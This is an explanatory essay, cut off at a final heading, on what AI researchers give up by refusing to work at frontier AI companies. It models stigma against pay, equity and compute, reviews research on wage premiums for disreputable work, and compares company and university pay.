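# Pay, Company Stock and Computing Power: What It Costs an AI Researcher to Refuse

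## Why does pay matter to whether researchers refuse to build superintelligence?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models and are known as frontier AI companies. Some of them are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system that would far exceed human ability at nearly every intellectual task. One way to build it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human work. Some researchers and campaigners think nobody could control superintelligence, and they want building it to become disreputable, as working on biological weapons is today.

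Unlike a law, which can shut a laboratory, a norm against building superintelligence works only through the people who might work there. Each of them weighs other people's disapproval against what he or she would lose by staying away. Those losses are large, because frontier AI companies offer very high pay, company stock, and computing power that few universities can match. So a moral campaign against this work also has to compete with the companies' offers.

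Stigma here means loss of standing among peers or the public because of one's work. Refusal means declining, for reasons of conscience, to take a job, do a task or stay with an employer, so an engineer can refuse a particular project and still keep the job. The cost of refusal is the pay, stock, research opportunities and security a person gives up by refusing.

### A rough inequality

Put simply, a person refuses when:

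```
personal discomfort + expected stigma
    >  lost pay + lost equity + lost research opportunity
```

- Personal discomfort is what the work would cost the person's conscience even if nobody else ever heard about it. It was presumably high for Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who resigned in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives*, quotes his charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".
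- Expected stigma is the loss of standing that the person foresees, scaled by how likely it is. It depends a great deal on whose opinion the person cares about. A former supervisor's contempt probably weighs more than a stranger's.
- Lost pay is the gap between the company's salary and the salary at the best job the person could take in good conscience. Someone with a good offer from a less controversial employer loses only the difference. Security, in the sense of a steady income, can go in here too.
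- Lost equity is the value of the shares in the employer, or rights to shares, that the person will now never own.
- Lost research opportunity covers the experiments that the person cannot run anywhere else, mostly for want of compute, the processing power that training and running AI models takes.

These terms have no natural common unit. To add them up, one has to ask what each is worth to the person in money, for instance how large a pay cut he or she would accept to be rid of the discomfort. (Economists have a related question, whether people demand extra pay for work that others disapprove of.)

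Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher puts her discomfort with the work at $150,000 a year and the stigma she expects from it at $50,000. If she left, she would lose $300,000 in pay, $400,000 in equity and $100,000 worth of research opportunity. She stays, because the $800,000 she would lose outweighs the $200,000 of discomfort and stigma she would avoid. Stigma alone would have to grow more than thirteenfold to make her leave. Now suppose a colleague has the same figures, except that he puts his discomfort at $760,000. He would stay by a margin of $40,000 if there were no stigma, but the stigma makes him leave by a margin of $10,000. A $20,000 raise would bring him back.

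If this is roughly right, a norm first sways the people who already have strong doubts and has almost no effect on the rest. It also means that an employer with enough money can undo some of the norm's effect by paying more. Stigma has the advantage over pay that it can grow on its own, because each visible refusal makes it a little more embarrassing for the next person to accept.

### What the inequality leaves out

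The largest omission is the belief that one's own presence makes the work safer. A researcher may think that whoever did the job instead, at this company or a rival, would take fewer precautions. For that researcher, refusing is the uncomfortable choice, and the discomfort term becomes negative. Taking the danger seriously doesn't by itself make a person leave. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport quotes a post that Evan Hubinger wrote while working as Anthropic's head of alignment science. Hubinger agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Fear of the technology evidently differs from discomfort with the job, and a campaign that raises the fear may not raise the discomfort.

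One argument against refusing is that someone else would take the job anyway. Anthropic made the same argument about itself in February 2026, when it gave up a promise not to go ahead without certain protections. Its reason, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports, was that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. The argument leaves a researcher who cares only about results with much less reason to refuse, but it doesn't affect one who refuses in order to keep out of something wrong. Companies also seldom pay enormous sums for people they could quickly replace, so the higher the offer, the less plausible it is that refusing it changes nothing.

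The inequality also covers only staying or leaving, but many people stay and object. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A copy of the list saved by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 267 signed anonymously. The signatories gave up very little compared with people who resign, and signing may have eased some of the discomfort that would otherwise have led a few of them to leave. Resignations are much rarer. Fortune counted Coxon's as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from these companies since 2023, a count that includes the July letter.

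### How strong the disapproval is

In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. By mid-2026 the institute's site seemed to show about 134,000 signatures. The signatories were asking for a ban, which is something governments do. The statement includes no request that researchers turn down jobs or that anyone think less of those who accept them.

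The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead rival AI efforts, should sign because each has said something to the effect that he would slow down if he could. The post questions their sincerity, citing Upton Sinclair's line about the man whose salary depends on his not understanding something. It calls on their employees to press them to sign, but it does not ask the employees to quit.

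The sharper attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) identifies the organiser as the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks. The center's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes it as joining a coalition, and Exame points out that the text has no stated author. But the contact addresses on the statement's site belong to the center, so it was very likely the organiser.

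About ninety people are on the list, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three Fields medallists, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The list also includes Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc, a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

The Center for AI Safety made three charges in its announcement, which Constantin and Exame summarise:

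- Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement and pitches it to investors as an advantage. The company's filing for the listing does contain both. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* (2026) describes a passage on a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
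- Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it set itself in 2023 for matching safeguards to risk. This is the February change.
- Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, among them California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment for The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), so its defence here comes from earlier statements. After Coxon resigned, a spokesperson told reporters that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Exame reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, denied that the policy change was a U-turn, and that the new version commits the company to public risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic would also consider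 delaying development if it were ahead of its rivals and judged that continuing would materially raise the risk of catastrophe. Its record on bills is mixed. It proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. In 2025 it openly backed a later California law, SB 53.

Amodei, the chief executive, had made a fuller case in October in reply to similar complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the choices Amodei cited, including backing SB 53, delaying a powerful model, clashing with the US Department of War over military use, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices involved substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The charge that Anthropic loosened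 its promises is well supported, but there is much less evidence that its caution is only branding.

A statement like this probably produces less stigma than the names on it suggest. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thought the text was so vague that almost anyone could sign it, and questioned some of the signatories' motives. By Dellinger's account, Verdon worries that Anthropic will use regulation to lock others into safety requirements, which is nearly the opposite of Tegmark's worry. The coalition agrees about Anthropic but has no shared view on whether building superintelligence is wrong, so an Anthropic researcher could escape most of the stigma by moving to a competitor. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* goes further and accuses the safety groups on the list of seeking power themselves, which gives researchers who want to dismiss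 the statement an argument for doing so.

Many Americans disapprove of AI, but their disapproval isn't aimed at researchers in particular. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces the backlash partly to data centres, which strain local resources, and to worries about electricity bills and jobs. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). People who work on frontier models can find plenty of others who disapprove or who think the disapproval is silly.

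### Prestige comes off the stigma first

A job at a frontier AI company is still a mark of success among AI researchers. Nobody seems to have surveyed them on how they rank such jobs, but most of the indirect evidence supports this view.

The MisAnthropic list is evidence that working at an AI company is not yet seen as disgraceful. No one on it gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta as a current employer, but several signatories cite past jobs at AI companies as credentials. Gretchen Krueger is listed as a former researcher at OpenAI and Igor Babuschkin as a co-founder of xAI. If such work were already disgraceful, people would leave it off when signing a letter against a company that does it. The accusation about courting employees also rests on the assumption that a reputation for safety attracts recruits. The National notes that insiders and elected officials have long seen Anthropic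 as the company that leans towards caution, which lets a recruit feel that joining is respectable.

Dellinger quotes Hendrycks saying that numerous AI safety groups agreed with the statement in private but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". Hendrycks is hardly neutral, and he named none of the groups. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who publicly calls Anthropic power-seeking, also declined to sign, but because he found the wording too strong. Stigma depends on disapproval that people can see, so if critics keep quiet for fear of losing Anthropic's goodwill, a researcher with a job offer will hear less criticism than exists.

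The stigma term in the inequality therefore has to be the standing a person loses with some people by taking the job, minus the standing they gain with others. For many young researchers this is probably still negative, so taking the job raises their standing. Until that changes, discomfort is the only thing weighing against the money, the shares and the compute.

Physicists faced a similar choice after 1945, when governments wanted them for weapons work, meaning research or engineering whose direct purpose is a nuclear weapon. Some declined. How much did they have to give up, and does an AI researcher who refuses today have to give up more?

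## Do people demand more money for work that others disapprove of?

Often they do. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that actors and opera singers earned so much partly because the public looked down on performing for money. He expected that if opinion changed, more people would apply and the pay would fall. Economists now call extra pay that makes up for a drawback of a job, such as a bad reputation, a compensating differential, or more plainly a pay premium.

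### Why the disliked job has to pay more

The economist Robert H. Frank, in *What price the moral high ground?* (1996), compares two copywriting jobs that are identical except that one advertises a product known to cause serious health problems and the other advertises the United Way, a charity. At equal pay, the charity gets too many applicants and the other employer too few, so the other employer has to raise its offer until enough people accept. The resulting difference in pay is the premium.

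The size of the gap depends on the last person the employer needs. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, use a model in which a person takes a job when:

```
wage - effort - (concern x perceived immorality)  >=  best alternative
```

Concern measures how much a person minds doing work that looks immoral. Rearranging the terms gives the lowest pay each person will accept, which is the value of their best alternative, plus the effort, plus concern times immorality. An employer with six posts has to meet the sixth-lowest of these amounts among the applicants. The average applicant's opinion doesn't matter, so a job can be widely despised and still pay no premium if enough capable people don't care.

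Suppose a company has six engineering posts, pays everyone in them the same, and gets ten equally able applicants. (The numbers are invented.) If nobody disapproved of the work, each of the ten would do it for $200,000 a year. Because some people do disapprove, the applicants want extra:

```
applicant        1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9   10
extra ($000)     0    0   10   20   40   60  100  150  250  400
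```

To fill six posts, the company has to pay enough to attract applicant 6, so it pays all six $260,000. This raises the wage bill from $1.2 million to $1.56 million, but an outsider would notice nothing because every post is filled. The first two applicants, who don't mind the work, each get an extra $60,000 because others object to it.

Now let the stigma grow, and everyone's extra with it:

| Stigma | Pay for each of the six | Wage bill |
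|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| As above | $260,000 | $1.56 million |
| Twice as strong | $320,000 | $1.92 million |
| Five times as strong | $500,000 | $3 million |

Suppose each engineer is worth $1 million a year to the company. At five times the original stigma, hiring applicant 6 means paying her $500,000 and raising the other five from $400,000 to $500,000, so she costs exactly the $1 million she is worth. If the stigma grows any stronger, the company does better to leave the sixth post empty, but by then its wage bill is two and a half times what it was under the original stigma. An employer that earned only $300,000 from each engineer would fill just four posts even under the original, mild stigma. As stigma grows, employers that earn less from each engineer are therefore the first to leave posts empty.

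The premium also falls sharply if ten more people with the same spread of prices apply, because the sixth-lowest price is then only $10,000 above the ordinary wage. And if the company hires from the original pool but bargains with each person separately, it pays its six engineers a total of $130,000 extra instead of $360,000.

### Does the premium show up in real pay?

Frank looked for this pay premium among American college graduates. In a large sample, he found that even crude measures of a job's moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in pay than the usual human capital variables, such as education and experience. Women chose morally satisfying jobs more often than men, but the men who chose them gave up just as much pay. He also cites older interviews in which executives said that past misconduct made recruiting harder. One railway executive still blamed the robber barons.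 The weakness of the pay comparison is that morally satisfying jobs may differ from other jobs in ways that the data miss, such as shorter hours or less pressure.

To measure disapproval directly, Schneider and colleagues had 177 Swiss university students rate industries from very moral to very immoral. They matched the ratings with the hourly wages of about 32,600 people in the Swiss labour force survey for 2010 to 2016. After allowing for age, experience, managerial duties, location, and the industry's size and sales, they found that an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral (roughly, the typical distance from the average) paid 14.8% more. Because they had picked the industries themselves, they repeated the exercise with a list drawn up by assistants who didn't know the research question. The premium was then 7.4% with student ratings and 9.1% with ratings from a broadly representative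 sample.

The list of immoral industries includes lending as well as tobacco and weapons, and finance pays well for reasons that probably have little to do with disapproval. The Swiss figures are therefore better evidence that a premium exists than of its exact size.

Top executives are a useful group to study because the public tends to identify them with what their companies do. Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, examined the pay of 5,775 executives at large listed US companies between 1992 and 2012. Executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling earned about $279,000 a year more than comparable executives elsewhere, or 24% of average pay. This sum is in 1982–84 dollars, so it would be much larger in today's money. The comparison accounts for company size, profits, risk, quality of governance, lobbying spending and a score for managerial ability. The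 premium was about $643,000 in tobacco, $196,000 in gambling and $186,000 in alcohol, which is the order one would expect if disapproval were the cause.

Because tobacco companies might just be unusual, Novak and Bilinski also looked for cases where disapproval differed but the business stayed much the same. Tobacco companies based in states that spent more on smoking prevention paid a higher premium. Pay at arms makers and sellers rose after a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. Pay also rose at ordinary companies that acquired a tobacco, alcohol or gambling business, though there were only ten such cases. None of these tests is decisive alone, but it's hard to think of one other explanation that fits them all.

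The association also seems to have hurt the executives' later careers. Chief executives in the three industries held 14% fewer seats on other companies' boards, and those in tobacco held 35% fewer. Among executives who left by the age of 50, the odds of finding another job within five years were 68% lower than for people leaving other industries. Novak and Bilinski think the premium compensates for losses like these.

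*Are there any negative career consequences for executives*, a later paper, reports no significant difference in executive pay between the same kinds of company and others, and no lasting harm to directors' careers. It describes this as a stark contrast with the American findings, so the premium for executives may be largely American.

### Refusing when it changes nothing

Pay data can't show whether people avoid harmful work to prevent the harm or to avoid taking part in it. The difference matters for AI because the standard argument against refusing a job is that someone else will take it. Schneider and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments that bear on this question.

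In their first experiment, 240 students in Zurich competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for jobs as advisers. In some groups the adviser had to recommend a good option to a client. In the others the adviser had to recommend the one option in ten that paid the client nothing and cut a donation for malaria treatment, while claiming in writing that it would save the most children. Everyone in the group could see photographs of those who had worked. Wages for the honest job settled near the predicted 2.90 francs. The dishonest job paid about 2.60 francs more on average, and the gap didn't close as the rounds went on. Fewer of the dishonest jobs were filled, because the computer-run employers had fixed limits on what they would pay.

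The researchers had first sorted the students with a dice game in which lying earned money and could hurt someone else. About a quarter lied for gain. When the job was dishonest, the liars requested a wage 91% of the time and the others 62% of the time. Making no request meant refusing the work even at 50 francs a round, the highest wage allowed. When the job was honest, the two groups behaved almost identically.

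Those students could still hope that staying out would spare a client. The second experiment, with 354 participants, ruled that out. The job was to send a false statement about gun deaths among American children and to move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Four jobs were done in every round whatever anyone decided, because simulated workers took any that the humans refused. A person who took the job could also reduce the transfer at a small personal cost, which a simulated worker never did, so anyone who cared only about the result should have applied.

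The more scrupulous students still applied less often (79% versus 97%), asked for higher pay when they did, and were hired about 21 percentage points less often. One participant gave up the session's earnings and left the room, knowing that this would not change the donations. In the last five rounds the job paid 0.95 francs, nearly twice the 0.50 that the researchers predicted it would pay if people cared only about money.

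The students demanded more money to do harm, but they did not accept less for a comparison job with a good purpose than for a neutral one. This is at odds with Frank's finding that graduates accept lower pay for morally satisfying work.

### Who is left to do the work

The process that raises the wage also selects workers who mind the work less. In the invented example, the four applicants who mind most drop out, and the six who mind least get the jobs at a wage raised by the others' reluctance. Schneider and colleagues found signs of this selection outside the laboratory as well. Students who had lied in the dice game were more willing to work for industries and companies that other people rated as immoral.

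It is less clear whether this makes the work more harmful. In the gun experiment, scrupulous workers chose the more decent way of doing the job 40% of the time and the others 16%, so driving out scrupulous workers should increase the harm. Yet workers hired for the harmful job behaved decently about 17 percentage points more often than those hired for the good one, which the researchers hadn't predicted. They tentatively suggest that better-paid people feel freer to be decent, or that people who feel compromised try to make up for it. Adjusting for wages reduced the difference to 10 points, which could be due to chance.

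A campaigner who wants nobody to build superintelligence may not care about this, because they see careful builders as not much better than careless ones. For someone who expects the work to go ahead regardless, it is the main objection to stigma. They disagree mostly about whether stigma could ever stop the work, and the wage arithmetic suggests it would have to become very strong to do so.

People in disreputable jobs also find ways to protect their self-respect. In 1999 the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner described how colleagues in stigmatised occupations can dwell on the job's useful purpose, talk about the parts that nobody objects to, and dismiss critics as ignorant or hypocritical. A debt collector might tell herself that she keeps credit cheap for honest borrowers. In the model this lowers a person's concern, and with it the minimum price, so stigma should deter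 recruits more than it drives out existing staff. The executives are a partial counterexample, because once Novak and Bilinski allowed for their high pay, those in tobacco, alcohol and gambling were more likely to leave than executives elsewhere.

Employers can try to improve their reputations. Among companies in the three industries, Novak and Bilinski found a smaller premium at those with a good record of charity and community work. If that holds for AI, Anthropic's reputation for caution saves it money on salaries.

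### Scientists who take less

Conversely, many scientists will give up pay for something they like about a job. Postdoctoral biologists often hold several job offers at once. Among one person's offers, those that leave more room for science, for example by letting them publish, tend to pay less. The pattern depends on comparing offers to the same person, probably because the most able people get offers with both higher pay and more room for science.

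According to *The Price of Silence*, scientists require extra pay to give up publishing, more if they care more about publishing and less if they care more about money. The extra pay also rises with ability and quality of training, so employers have to pay the most for secrecy from the scientists they most want to hire. Scientists who publish mainly to get their next job require less than those who publish to advance knowledge.

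These scientists also choose between universities and industry according to their tastes. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Compared with students who preferred a university career, those who preferred industry cared less about independence, publishing and the esteem of their peers, and more about salary and access to resources. The survey recorded preferences, so it doesn't show how much pay anyone gave up. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* puts the pay gap between universities and industry at 28%, but only 13% after allowing for differences between the people in each. A raw gap can therefore overstate what a researcher loses by choosing a university.

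### What carries over to AI researchers

The reasoning about the last person hired applies to any employer, and it suggests that stigma would cost frontier AI companies little for ordinary engineering posts, which have many qualified applicants, and much more for the few specialists whom nobody can replace. If even a few of those specialists objected to the work, pay for the rest could rise sharply. The specialists would also be the hardest people to persuade to refuse, since they have the largest offers to turn down.

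These percentages don't carry over to AI. Premiums of 7% to 24% are small next to the pay gap between AI companies and universities, so stigma can't be the main reason AI companies pay more. It may not be raising pay at all yet, because AI work still carries prestige. In the model, prestige acts like a negative premium, so some people would take the job for less than an ordinary wage. The career penalty for tobacco executives doesn't carry over to AI either, at least for now.

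The gun experiment adds evidence that many people refuse work they find wrong even when someone else is certain to do it instead. But the students had to spread a statement they knew to be false. AI researchers disagree about whether their work will do harm at all, and some think it will do enormous good. It's much easier to take a job when people disagree about whether it's wrong, so AI researchers would probably refuse less often than the students did.

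The finding that people sort into jobs by conscience is the hardest to apply to AI researchers. The dice game identifies people who will hurt someone for a few francs, and there is no evidence that AI companies attract such people. Stigma might drive out the staff who worry most about the technology, or it might not affect them because they think their presence helps. None of these studies tested either possibility.

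The research on scientists concerns people much more like AI researchers, but its assumption that scientists must accept lower pay to do the work they prefer no longer fits. That was usually true for a biologist who wanted to do open science. An AI researcher who wants to run large experiments may find the computing power and the money at the same company, and would lose both by refusing to work there.

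## How much more do AI companies pay than universities?

A mid-career researcher at a frontier AI company probably earns six to sixteen times as much as a computer science professor of similar seniority, counting stock at the value in the company's books. The ratio is lower for new doctoral graduates and has reached about two hundred for a handful of star researchers. The university figures come from a good annual survey. The company figures come from published accounts and newspaper reports, and some of the largest have no named source.

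### What universities pay

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments, surveys those that award doctorates every year. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* gives the salaries in effect on 10 July 2025. These are the US medians from CRA's *Faculty Salaries*, the part of the survey that deals with pay:

| Post | Nine months | Same rate for twelve months |
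|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher | $66,504 | $88,700 |
| Assistant professor | $131,032 | $174,700 |
| Associate professor | $149,014 | $198,700 |
| Full professor | $203,943 | $271,900 |

The survey reports pay for nine months, roughly an academic year. Professors can often add summer pay from research grants, and the right-hand column shows what they would earn with three full months of it. Many get less, so the twelve-month figures probably make the gap with companies look a little smaller than it is. Universities don't give stock and seldom pay large bonuses. Some professors consult or found companies, but salary is nearly all of what most of them earn.

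Professors' pay also varies much less than pay at AI companies. Full professors' average nine-month pay is about $156,000 in departments at the 10th percentile and $273,000 in those at the 90th, though a few famous professors earn more. The median for full professors is $230,000 at private universities and $201,000 at public ones. Someone good enough to interest OpenAI could get a better university offer than most people, but probably not much more than twice the median.

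A researcher who refuses a frontier AI company doesn't have to go to a university. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* describes a survey of 150 organisations by NACE, a US association of colleges and employers. The organisations expected to pay new engineering PhDs an average starting salary of $117,375 in 2026, 7.2% less than the year before, and new computer science PhDs slightly more. The median salary for new assistant professors was $128,000 for nine months. Good AI specialists can surely earn more than the NACE average, which may leave out stock. Still, the large pay gap seems to be between the frontier AI companies and nearly everybody else, including most other private employers.

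### What the company accounts show

OpenAI's British subsidiary must publish accounts, which show how its pay divides between cash and stock. According to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), the subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £87.3 million on wages and about £168 million on stock. Average total pay was about £2.3 million, up from £1.1 million in 2024, and about £794,000 of it was wages. In dollars, Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts the averages at about $1.06 million in wages and $2 million in stock.

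The wage figure is so high that it very likely includes cash bonuses, which the published breakdown doesn't separate from salary. Singh (2025) mentions in *OpenAI sets new record for highest employee pay in tech startup history* that OpenAI was offering $555,000 a year plus equity for a Head of Preparedness, a senior post in charge of reducing risks from its models. Ordinary engineers in London are unlikely to have salaries twice that.

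London isn't typical of OpenAI either, because it is the company's largest research centre outside the United States. The office also has sales, marketing and government affairs staff, who presumably earn much less than the researchers. According to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), the best-paid researchers and engineers may raise average pay considerably. It also reports that average headcount doubled from 55 in one year, so many staff were new and some may have received joining bonuses.

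Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its stock-market listing. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports personnel costs of $1.711 billion in the latest quarter, about $1.1 billion of it stock, for 5,300 staff. Over a full year this would come to roughly $1.3 million per person, with $830,000 in stock and $460,000 in everything else. Here are the two companies side by side:

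| Average per employee | Salary and cash bonus | Stock, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in London, 2025 | $1.06 million | $2.0 million | $3.1 million |
| Anthropic, 2026, at a yearly rate | under $460,000 | $830,000 | $1.3 million |

Anthropic's cash figure is an upper limit because personnel costs normally include benefits and payroll taxes. The total is probably too low, for two reasons. Anthropic grew from about 940 staff at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so many of the 5,300 may have worked for only part of the quarter. More importantly, the stock expense leaves out restricted stock units (promises of shares) because these depended on the listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* puts the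 expense still to come from those units at $23.7 billion, or about $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 staff. The company expects to book this expense over a little more than two years on average.

An executive's pay for a single year can leave out large gains on stock options granted earlier, as it does at Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei's 2025 pay included a salary of $654,167, $9.26 million in stock units and $4.03 million in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received only $720,250 in total, nearly all of it salary, because he got no new stock that year. But in 2024 he had received options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each. At the $17.66 share price that the prospectus uses for the end of 2025, the shares covered by his remaining options were worth about $228 million more than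 he would have to pay for them.

Google and Meta employ far more salespeople and ordinary software engineers than AI researchers, so their company-wide pay figures would be a poor guide to what an AI researcher earns there.

### OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock

The best-known pay figure in the industry is OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025, about $1.5 million per employee. It appears in *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal article about financial data that OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI declined to comment.

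The calculation divides a year's expense for stock pay by about 4,000 staff. Investors saw the data in the summer of 2025, so part of the expense was still a forecast, but it fits later figures well. The article also puts compensation at 46% of revenue for 2025, and Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, gives actual revenue of $13.07 billion. That implies compensation of $6.0 billion, or $1.5 million for each of 4,000 people.

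A stock expense is an accounting estimate. The company values an award when it grants it and spreads the cost over the years in which the employee earns it. According to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, OpenAI hasn't paid out the stock expense in the London accounts, and staff can't freely sell their shares while the company is private. Employees end up with more than the expensed amount if the shares rise, as OpenAI's did, and less if the company fails.

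The Journal compared OpenAI with 18 large technology companies in the year before each went public, using data from the research firm Equilar and adjusting for inflation. OpenAI's figure was more than seven times what Google disclosed for 2003 and 34 times the average for the 18 companies, which puts that average at about $44,000. Stock pay averaged about 6% of revenue across the companies in the analysis, compared with 46% at OpenAI, 33% at Palantir and 15% at Google. Only the electric-vehicle maker Rivian had a higher percentage than OpenAI, and it had no revenue yet.

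The comparison probably makes OpenAI look somewhat more extreme than it is. A company whose stock units depend on a listing can leave them out of its expenses until it lists, as Anthropic did. If some of the 18 did the same, their staff had more stock than the comparison shows. OpenAI had also stayed private long enough to become far more valuable than most companies, with investors valuing it at $500 billion in October 2025. Neither point comes close to explaining a 34-fold difference.

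### Why the average misleads

When a few people receive most of the money, the average is a poor guide to what a typical employee gets. Suppose OpenAI's 4,000 staff shared $6 billion in stock, and 200 of them received half. (The split is invented.) Those 200 would get $15 million each, and the other 3,800 would average about $790,000. If instead 100 people received two thirds, they would get $40 million each and everyone else would average about $510,000. The company-wide average is $1.5 million in both cases, well above the average for the rest of the staff.

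OpenAI hasn't published the real split. Infobae reports that pay for the company's most senior researchers has risen 50% since 2022 and in some cases exceeds $10 million a year, so a split like one of these is plausible. An engineer wondering what she would give up by refusing should therefore look at her own offer, because the average may make refusing seem two or three times as costly as it would be for her.

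The average can also mislead when it covers more than one year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* divides all of Anthropic's outstanding employee stock awards by its headcount and gets nearly $44 million per employee, but people built up those holdings over several years, mostly while the shares were cheap.

OpenAI seems to plan to keep paying this way. In the investor data, stock pay was projected to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. Reuters' *OpenAI Earmarks $50B for Employee Stock Grant* (2026) relays a report in The Information, which cited two unnamed people, that the company had set aside a stock pool for staff equal to 10% of its shares, worth $50 billion at the October valuation. Reuters could not verify the report. At the planned rate of growth, the pool would last until sometime in 2029, assuming grants roughly keep pace with the stock pay expense.

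### The bidding of 2025

Companies paid AI researchers well long before 2025. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a New York Times estimate that DeepMind, the London company Google bought in 2014, spent about $345,000 per employee. OpenAI now spends about nine times as much per employee in London, without adjusting for inflation. Top pay had reached about $500,000 by 2017, and packages for top-level software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023.

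In the summer of 2025 Meta began recruiting researchers from rival companies for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its packages ran as high as $300 million over four years, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. They included large cash bonuses and money to replace stock that recruits would forfeit by leaving. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, visited candidates at home. More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, left for a package that Bloomberg put at hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, which Apple declined to match.

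The Journal also reported rare offers of about $1 billion. The best-known refusal came from Andrew Tulloch, who had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to the Journal, he turned down a package from Meta that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, but he joined the company a few months later. Because he was choosing between two AI companies, his decision reveals little about refusal on grounds of conscience. It does suggest that even an enormous sum may not be enough when the alternative is also attractive.

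OpenAI responded in August 2025 with one-off bonuses for some research and engineering staff, worth millions of dollars in some cases. Later reports mention retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, which doesn't quite match the earlier account. OpenAI also told staff it would drop a rule that made them wait at least six months to own any of their stock.

These sums differ a great deal in how far anyone can check them:

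- The London pay figures, Anthropic's personnel costs and its executives' pay come from documents that the companies had to file. The $555,000 salary is the sum OpenAI announced for the post.
- The $1.5 million average comes from OpenAI's own data, but only by way of a newspaper that saw it.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed publicly that Meta was offering his staff bonuses of $100 million, and that nobody had accepted so far. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real. Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure added together different kinds of pay.
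- The $300 million packages, the billion-dollar offers, Pang's pay and the retention bonuses rest on press reports, with no published contract to confirm them.

Altman and Stone could both be roughly right if the $100 million was the total value of a multi-year package. Each also had a reason to describe it as he did. Altman could make people who left for Meta look as though they had gone for the money, and Stone would not have wanted every later candidate to expect that much.

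### Why anyone would pay this much

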